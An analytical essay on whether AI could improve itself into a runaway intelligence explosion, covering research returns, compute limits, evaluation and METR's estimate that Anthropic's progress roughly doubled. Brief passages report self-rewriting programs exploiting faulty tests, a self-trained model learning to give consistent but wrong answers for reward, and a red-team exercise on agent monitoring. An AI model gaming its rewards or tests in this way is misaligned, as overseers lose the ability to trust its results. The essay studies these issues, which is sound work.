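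Even the encouraging estimate of 2.58 depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it another way, the estimate fell to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, although the difference from 1 could be due to chance. Even so, a value of 0.9 would rule out a runaway only after research effort had risen several hundredfold. Nobody has seen what AI companies do when research labour grows by a factor of 10,000 and compute stays fixed, so an estimate based on ordinary years of hiring may not apply.

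More researchers could also make better use of each experiment by thinking harder about which ones to run, or by running small ones and predicting the result at full size. If a company can learn what it needs from models a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this multiplier makes no difference to a runaway as long as it stays constant, but AI systems that kept getting better at such predictions would keep raising it. Bradshaw doubted that AI would ever have a formula for predicting full-size results like the one the Wrights used for lift. Researchers now have a partial one, because they can train small models to forecast fairly well how accurately a large one will predict text.

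### Gains that appear only in larger models

Small experiments are less useful if an improvement works only in large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is an example. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives figures from a 2025 study that compared it with an older design, the LSTM. In training runs of about 10^15 operations, the LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute to match the transformer. At 10^17 operations it needed 28 times as much, and at the scale researchers used when they introduced the transformer in 2017, an estimated 91 times. Someone who tested both designs only in tiny models would have seriously underrated the transformer.

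Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing unless T also rises. If AI worked like this, a huge number of AI researchers could develop superb algorithms and still lack the compute to benefit from them.

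But companies may have found so many algorithms that favour large models because they were building larger models every year. A company with fixed hardware would have reason to look for algorithms that do more with the same compute, as university researchers already do. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think rapid self-improvement might still be feasible, with research heading in a different direction.

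Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the effect on r is probably small. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains its best model with 10^25 operations in 2025, then uses new algorithms and 3 × 10^25 operations in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new ones seem 3.3 times as efficient. To measure the gain relevant to a software-only explosion, the company should instead test the new algorithms at the 2025 scale. If the old ones would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match the result, the new ones are only 2.5 times as efficient at that scale.

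That correction, though small, matters a great deal if r is close to 1. Suppose the inputs to research triple in the same year. A gain of 3.3 times then gives an r of about 1.1, and a gain of 2.5 times gives about 0.83. These numbers are invented and aren't evidence about real companies, but they show that a small effect could decide whether progress accelerates. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the measurements that would settle the question.

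A company with a fixed stock of chips can also make a training run larger by running it for longer. A million chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would do 10^26 operations in about three days, and about thirty times as many in three months. The longer run would make possible some of the gains that need scale, but the company could make this increase only once, and the chips would not be available for experiments in the meantime.

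### Kaplan on algorithms and compute

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026, gives Anthropic's figures for the abilities of its models over time. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, even some that were the best available, took less than 10^26 operations to train. According to a Chinese report on the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run.

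This seems to support premise 5 strongly, but Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true because the final training run uses only part of a company's compute. The rest goes into experiments, generating artificial training data, and reinforcement learning. Better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train each model, but Anthropic found those algorithms while its computing power was growing.

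Kaplan's figures therefore show that better models do not need ever larger training runs. They don't show how many of the same algorithms Anthropic would have found with only the chips it owned in 2023. Tadepalli points out that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for them, so it is hard to find a period when software improved and compute stayed fixed. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and use a model in which investment in compute drives algorithmic progress. Their model therefore rules out a software-only runaway by assumption.

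### Waiting for results

Even with plenty of compute, a better AI system can't start work until the company has trained it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines the generation time as the time one trip around the feedback loop takes, and shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. The formulas behind r leave out this delay, because in them each tiny improvement speeds up research immediately.

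Growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose a system is twice as good as today's, and every three months a new generation squares that multiple. The systems are then 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 times as good as today's, with the last arriving after a year. The percentage gain rises with every generation, but the multiple is still finite after any number of generations.

Better software can shorten the generation time, but a gain in efficiency that is used for speed can't also be used to make the model more capable. If training becomes ten times as efficient, a 100-day run takes ten days, provided the company trains a model no better than the last one. If it puts the whole gain into a more capable model, the run still takes 100 days. It can also divide the gain between the two. Adding chips shortens training only up to a point, because training is a long series of small adjustments,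 each starting from the result of the last. A million adjustments at one second each take nearly 12 days on any number of chips.

Experiments often have to run one after another, too. Suppose a project consists of 20 experiments, each taking three days, and people need four days after each one to decide what to do next. The project takes 140 days. If AI made those decisions instantly, the project would still take 60 days, making it only 2.3 times as fast.

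Researchers could avoid some of the waiting by running the possible next experiments before they know which one they will need. If each experiment has two possible outcomes, a team could complete three steps in the time of one by running seven experiments at once instead of three in turn. Ten steps would take 1,023 experiments. This saves time but requires more compute, which a software-only process cannot get.

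Some improvements don't require training a new model. The Darwin Gödel machine, for example, rewrote the tools around a fixed language model, so each generation took hours instead of months. But its gains levelled off, and larger ones seem likely to require training. Training time would prevent an infinite runaway, but not a very fast one if a useful generation took only a week or two.

### Knowing which model is better

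A search can keep only the improvements that its evaluator recognises, and programs that rewrite themselves have already learned to exploit faulty tests. A test that is never exploited can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Fully testing a new training method means training a large model with it and trying that model on real work. This is slow and expensive, so AI researchers rely on cheaper measures such as pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text before any reinforcement learning (lower is better). The table compares pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index for four OpenAI models, as 机器之心 reports them.

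| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A program that selected models by pretraining loss would have kept GPT-4.5 and discarded o3, which was much more capable, because pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan uses this comparison to argue against relying on pretraining loss alone to decide when AI companies should slow down, but a self-improving system that relied on it would have the same problem. The rewards used in reinforcement learning can also be unreliable. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and Kaplan warns that heavy training can amplify the effect of a reward mistake in even one of them.

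A model could judge its own work instead. This helps if it judges answers better than it produces them, a difference researchers call the generation–verification gap. Suppose a model gets 40 out of 100 answers right, then checks them all and accepts 36 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. Two-thirds of the accepted answers are right, so training on them could raise the model's accuracy from 40% towards 67%. But the model could not detect the errors in the 18 wrong answers. If it checks its work the same way in the next round, it will accept them again, and the improvement will stop.

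Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern in *Mind the Gap*, where they had models of various sizes filter their own answers and learn from the ones they kept. A version of the gap grew with pretraining compute, which is encouraging for self-improvement. But the gains usually stopped after two or three rounds, and the models improved little on questions of fact, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

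Agreement among a model's answers is another possible test. Shafayat and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded a model for giving its most common answer. At first it improved at mathematics about as fast as a model trained with the correct answers. With longer training, it learned to get the reward by giving consistent but wrong answers.

Training on unfiltered output has a different problem. If a fact appears once in every million sentences, a model that writes a million sentences has a 37% chance of leaving it out, and a successor trained only on those sentences would never learn it. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained this way for several generations lose rare information first and eventually produce nonsense. Companies can avoid most of this damage by keeping the original human data and checking what they add to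 it.

An outside checker removes much of the difficulty of training a model on its own output. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that wrote and solved its own programming problems, while a computer ran the code to check the answers. The model outperformed others trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

AI research falls between programming and history in how easily its results can be checked. A computer can measure how quickly a model trains or how many problems it solves. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that AI's progress in fields with checkable answers persuaded him that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The argument is reasonable for gains in efficiency, but weaker for gains in medical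 or political judgement, because the people or systems grading a new model would need that judgement themselves. A poor evaluator can stop progress in these areas altogether, since a larger search would only find more ways to score well without improving.

### Thinkism

In his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence also needs facts from the outside world. He used "thinkism" to mean the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. In his view, a superhuman mind that read every paper in biology would still not know how to stop people from ageing, because the papers do not contain the answer. Finding it would require experiments on cells, animals and people, which grow and age at their own pace. Physicists similarly had to build accelerators to find out what particles do.

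Simulation can replace some experiments, but it still depends on others. DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape in minutes or hours, when measuring it in a laboratory might take months, but it learned to do this from about 170,000 shapes that scientists had already measured. A program can in principle calculate how molecules behave from the laws of physics without any such data, but an exact calculation quickly becomes impossible as the number of particles grows. Describing 300 interacting particles with two states each can take 2^300 numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Programs therefore have to use approximations, and someone has to compare these with experiments to find out where they fail.

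Another reply is that people learn far less from their observations than they could. Better reasoning does reduce the number of observations a mind needs, but not to zero. Yudkowsky suggests in *That Alien Message* (2008) that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a possible explanation by the third frame. Perhaps it would, but it could not tell from three frames that general relativity was more accurate than Newton's theory, because the two predict practically the same fall. To decide between them, it would need evidence such as Mercury's orbit.

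Suppose a drug cuts the five-year risk of a heart attack from 2% to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers need about 11,000 patients per group. If they can identify patients whose risk is 10%, and the drug reduces it by the same proportion, they need only about 2,000 per group. A more intelligent researcher could therefore plan a trial about a fifth of the size, but would still have to wait five years for the results, unless a blood test could reliably show sooner whether the drug works.

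The need for outside facts, like the limit on algorithmic information, matters less for the feedback loop itself, because AI experiments run inside computers. A lack of data about the rest of the world may still limit the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of text and better material for later training. A company can probably gain from better filtering only once. AI systems could build new training tasks themselves, but would need outside information to make tasks about medicine or politics realistic.

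Within a few months, an AI system could become far better than people at designing AI, but its knowledge of ageing would still be limited to what experiments had shown. It would probably choose much better experiments, so biology would advance faster, but the pace would still depend partly on the speed of laboratory work and biological processes.

### Naam's case against an explosion

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, combines several of these limits in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He asks whether AI progress would run away even if AI systems did all the research on their own successors. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be about five to ten times as strong as it is now just to sustain itself.

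That is a much larger shortfall than Cunningham and colleagues found, although Naam refers to their model. With their preferred figures, doubling the strength of the loop would more than close the gap. With the lowest estimate of efficiency gains, however, the loop would have to be nearly five times as strong, or about ten times if Anthropic's engineers have only doubled their productivity. The size of the shortfall therefore depends mostly on numbers that nobody has measured well, and Naam asks for better data.

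Naam's case against a runaway rests mainly on diminishing returns. He argues that impressive gains in AI's measured abilities bring much smaller gains in practice, that ideas get harder to find, and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. He also thinks real AI research is harder than benchmarks suggest. None of these is a fixed limit, and a loop too weak to produce a runaway today could become strong enough if AI took over more of the research. Naam allows for breakthroughs that would change his conclusion, and he expects AI to keep improving incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology.

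The need for ever more resources counts most directly against premise 5, because fixed hardware rules out adding more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that if the software loop alone is too weak, AI could still drive an explosion by improving chip technology, or by also automating chip production.

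## How much AI now speeds up AI research

Naam asked for better data in September 2026, and six weeks later METR published some. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to find out how fast the company's models were improving and how much of that speed came from AI.

### METR at Anthropic

The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and studied the company's records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The records covered unreleased models, but METR did not try those models itself. METR took no payment for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

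Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can state the problem clearly and grade the answer. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives METR's estimates of the rate of progress since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate.

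| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Index scores of Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index scores of models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement of Anthropic | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The confidence interval is too narrow. It allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models or method, and most of the other methods fitted the data about equally well (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

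METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The earlier figures for Anthropic may be too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Much less evidence is available for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI has increased the computing power for its coding agents a hundredfold, but this shows how much AI the company uses rather than how much faster its models improve. DeepMind's 1% cut in Gemini's training time is a single improvement. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, but they were looking for weaknesses in how the company monitors its agents.

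Over a single year, a faster trend can look much like a sudden jump. The index for Anthropic's models now rises by about 29 points a year, which implies that it rose by about 15 a year before. A single jump of 14 points on top of the usual 15 would give the same total. Anthropic's Mythos models could have caused such a jump, because they seem to belong to a new and larger tier. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that such a gain might be temporary.

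Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that this explanation could fit the public models alone, but argues that it does not fit the unreleased ones, which kept improving at the faster rate. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a member of the forum LessWrong, redrew the chart with both a jump and a new trend. The result fitted well, and the new trend was 1.63 times as steep as the old one. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which agrees with Kaplan's view that algorithms have mattered more.

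METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes this share to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. If the true acceleration is a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, AI's part is a factor of about 1.3 at the same share.

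### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other companies speed up. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this finding, which is one of the most important for premise 5.

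METR has at least criticised Anthropic before. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey about AI's usefulness provided little evidence, partly because the sample was too small, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

Anthropic's own public estimate was slightly lower than METR's. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company wrote in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa writes that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the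 company's early warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra thinks Anthropic has already reached the threshold in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra's reading is reasonable, but METR compared recent progress with a period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, and the policy refers to the fastest earlier rate.

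### Eight times as much code

Anthropic published figures in June, in an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day to the company's codebase as in 2024, and by May Claude was writing more than 80% of that code. Favaro and Clark say the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the real gain in researchers' output, though some of his colleagues dispute his assumptions. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that their output depends equally on code and on everything else they do. If they produce eight times as much code and the rest of their work stays the same, their output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

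This result hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would have moved much of their time from coding to other work. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made each hour of coding more than 20 times as productive, which would have freed a lot of time. If code is a good substitute, they would have spent more time coding, and a fivefold gain per hour would have been enough. Kwa gets a factor between 2.7 and 3 in both cases.

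The quality of the code makes more difference. In a 2025 METR trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.8 times as many lines per task, a value within that range, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI helping less with the most important code, and estimates a roughly twofold gain.

People also write code they would never have bothered with otherwise. Kwa's colleagues have built a web page for watching their AI agents, and one colleague redid a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Kwa's central guess is that coding agents had made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

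Extra code speeds up research only if someone can decide what code is worth having and check that it works. Favaro and Clark report that Anthropic's engineers now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, and that staff have many more ideas than the company can pursue.

### What people still decide

Favaro and Clark say that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is much worse at choosing goals. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, a model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These gains depend on how slow the original code was, so they don't show how much faster Anthropic can train its real models.

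Claude has also done well in a more open-ended project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The agents' method also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

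Anthropic tested judgement more directly, using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. Various models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%. But at another 127 moments, chosen because the researcher had made a good decision, the models won only about 20%. Claude is getting better at spotting mistakes of this kind, but that does not mean it could direct a whole project.

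*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents had no score to improve. Researchers gave the agents the questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. The people who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work. The agents could build and run experiments, but they were bad at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and noticing that an approach had failed and starting again. Epoch found similar weaknesses when it gave models its own research tasks.

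Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. At Anthropic, it is the whole company that has sped up, including the people who choose the experiments and the computers it keeps buying. An automatic loop needs a signal to replace human judgement, such as a test that marks answers right or wrong, and these signals work much better for code than for choosing what to study. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

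This objection is strong against the idea that Claude is already improving itself, but weaker against premise 4, which requires only that improvements feed back into whatever finds the next ones. A company can meet that requirement with people still in charge. Favaro and Clark argue that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, because each researcher could direct far more work. But if choosing directions takes 5% of the original work and AI cannot speed it up, research can become at most 20 times as fast.

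### Cotra's tenfold speed-up

Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace requires much more than doubling the speed of each researcher. The argument has three steps:

1. Models improve because of better algorithms and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally, and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
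2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If these are equally important and only the researchers speed up, they have to work four to nine times as fast to make discoveries two to three times as fast.
3. Faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so researchers have to speed up further just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate is now ten times.

A tenfold speedup would let each researcher do ten days of work in one day. If more capable models speed researchers up further, and those researchers then produce the next models sooner, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive, and it assumes that the acceleration compounds.

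Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls in October, estimating on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence, for good reason. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In an earlier poll, in March, Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI had multiplied their output by about four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as a fourfold speedup of everything the staff did, including meetings and thinking.

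Even a twelvefold gain might not be enough for the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that it needed roughly a tenfold gain by the time of Claude Opus 4.8, and 15% more for each further index point. If Anthropic's best internal model in October was ten points ahead of Opus 4.8, the loop would need a gain of nearly 40 times. This calculation uses an average, however, and the loop could have been stronger in recent months.

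### A doubling that fades

Progress can double in speed for a year even if r is well below 1. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes three times as much research as the last, and research effort triples every year. Efficiency then doubles once a year, and r is about 0.63. Now suppose AI suddenly triples every researcher's productivity and never raises it further. The table shows what happens.

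| Year after the change | Doublings of efficiency in that year |
|---|---|
| First | 1.8 |
| Second | 1.2 |
| Third | 1.05 |

Someone who measured only the first year would find progress nearly twice as fast as before. But the researchers have only made the easier discoveries sooner, and the pace then falls back to where it was.

To keep up two doublings a year, research effort would have to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold, so AI would have to triple the researchers' productivity again every year. AI doing all the research on fixed hardware could keep up that pace only if r were at least 1.

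METR's estimate is compatible with r being above or below 1. It also comes from a company that was adding people and computers. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the acceleration, and Kwa puts the growth in compute at about threefold a year. METR's estimate is good evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, but we can infer very little from it about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips.

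Forecasters have nevertheless changed their dates a lot because of it. Lifland and colleagues now expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI researchers it would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model implied a chance of under 4% that AI would speed up progress as much as they now think it has. That is a good reason to revise the model, but also not to rely heavily on its new dates.

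One of the simpler models they consulted predicts superintelligence in about a year, but it assumes an answer to the question about r, namely that software alone can sustain a runaway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such AI researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. Small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can change these dates a lot.

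### Measurements that would settle more

Repeating METR's assessment a year later would be very informative. If the pace had risen well above twice the old rate, while staff and compute had grown no faster than before, AI's help would be growing more than enough to make up for discoveries getting harder. A fall back towards the old rate would suggest a one-off gain. If progress stayed at about twice the old rate, AI's help would still have to be growing to offset the harder discoveries, but it would be hard to tell whether it would grow fast enough to cause a runaway.

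Adding a speed-up figure for one more date can change a forecast. When Lifland and colleagues required their model to match a speed-up of 1.7 in November, its median date for superhuman AI researchers was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the median later, because it implied that AI's contribution had grown more slowly than the model otherwise predicted.

Estimating r takes more detailed figures. A company would need the comparisons of old and new algorithms that Davidson has asked for, and a record of how much labour and experimental compute it used to find the new ones. Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, which METR saw but could not publish, might supply part of this. A company that gives some researchers a new model early should compare the discoveries each group makes, rather than the amount of code. To find out whether AI could replace the people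 who now choose the experiments, evaluators would need tests more like the one with the NeurIPS papers.

The existing tests are also becoming too easy for the models. METR noted that models were nearing the maximum score on more of Anthropic's benchmarks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure. If scores rise more slowly in 2027, progress may have slowed, or the tests may no longer contain enough hard questions.
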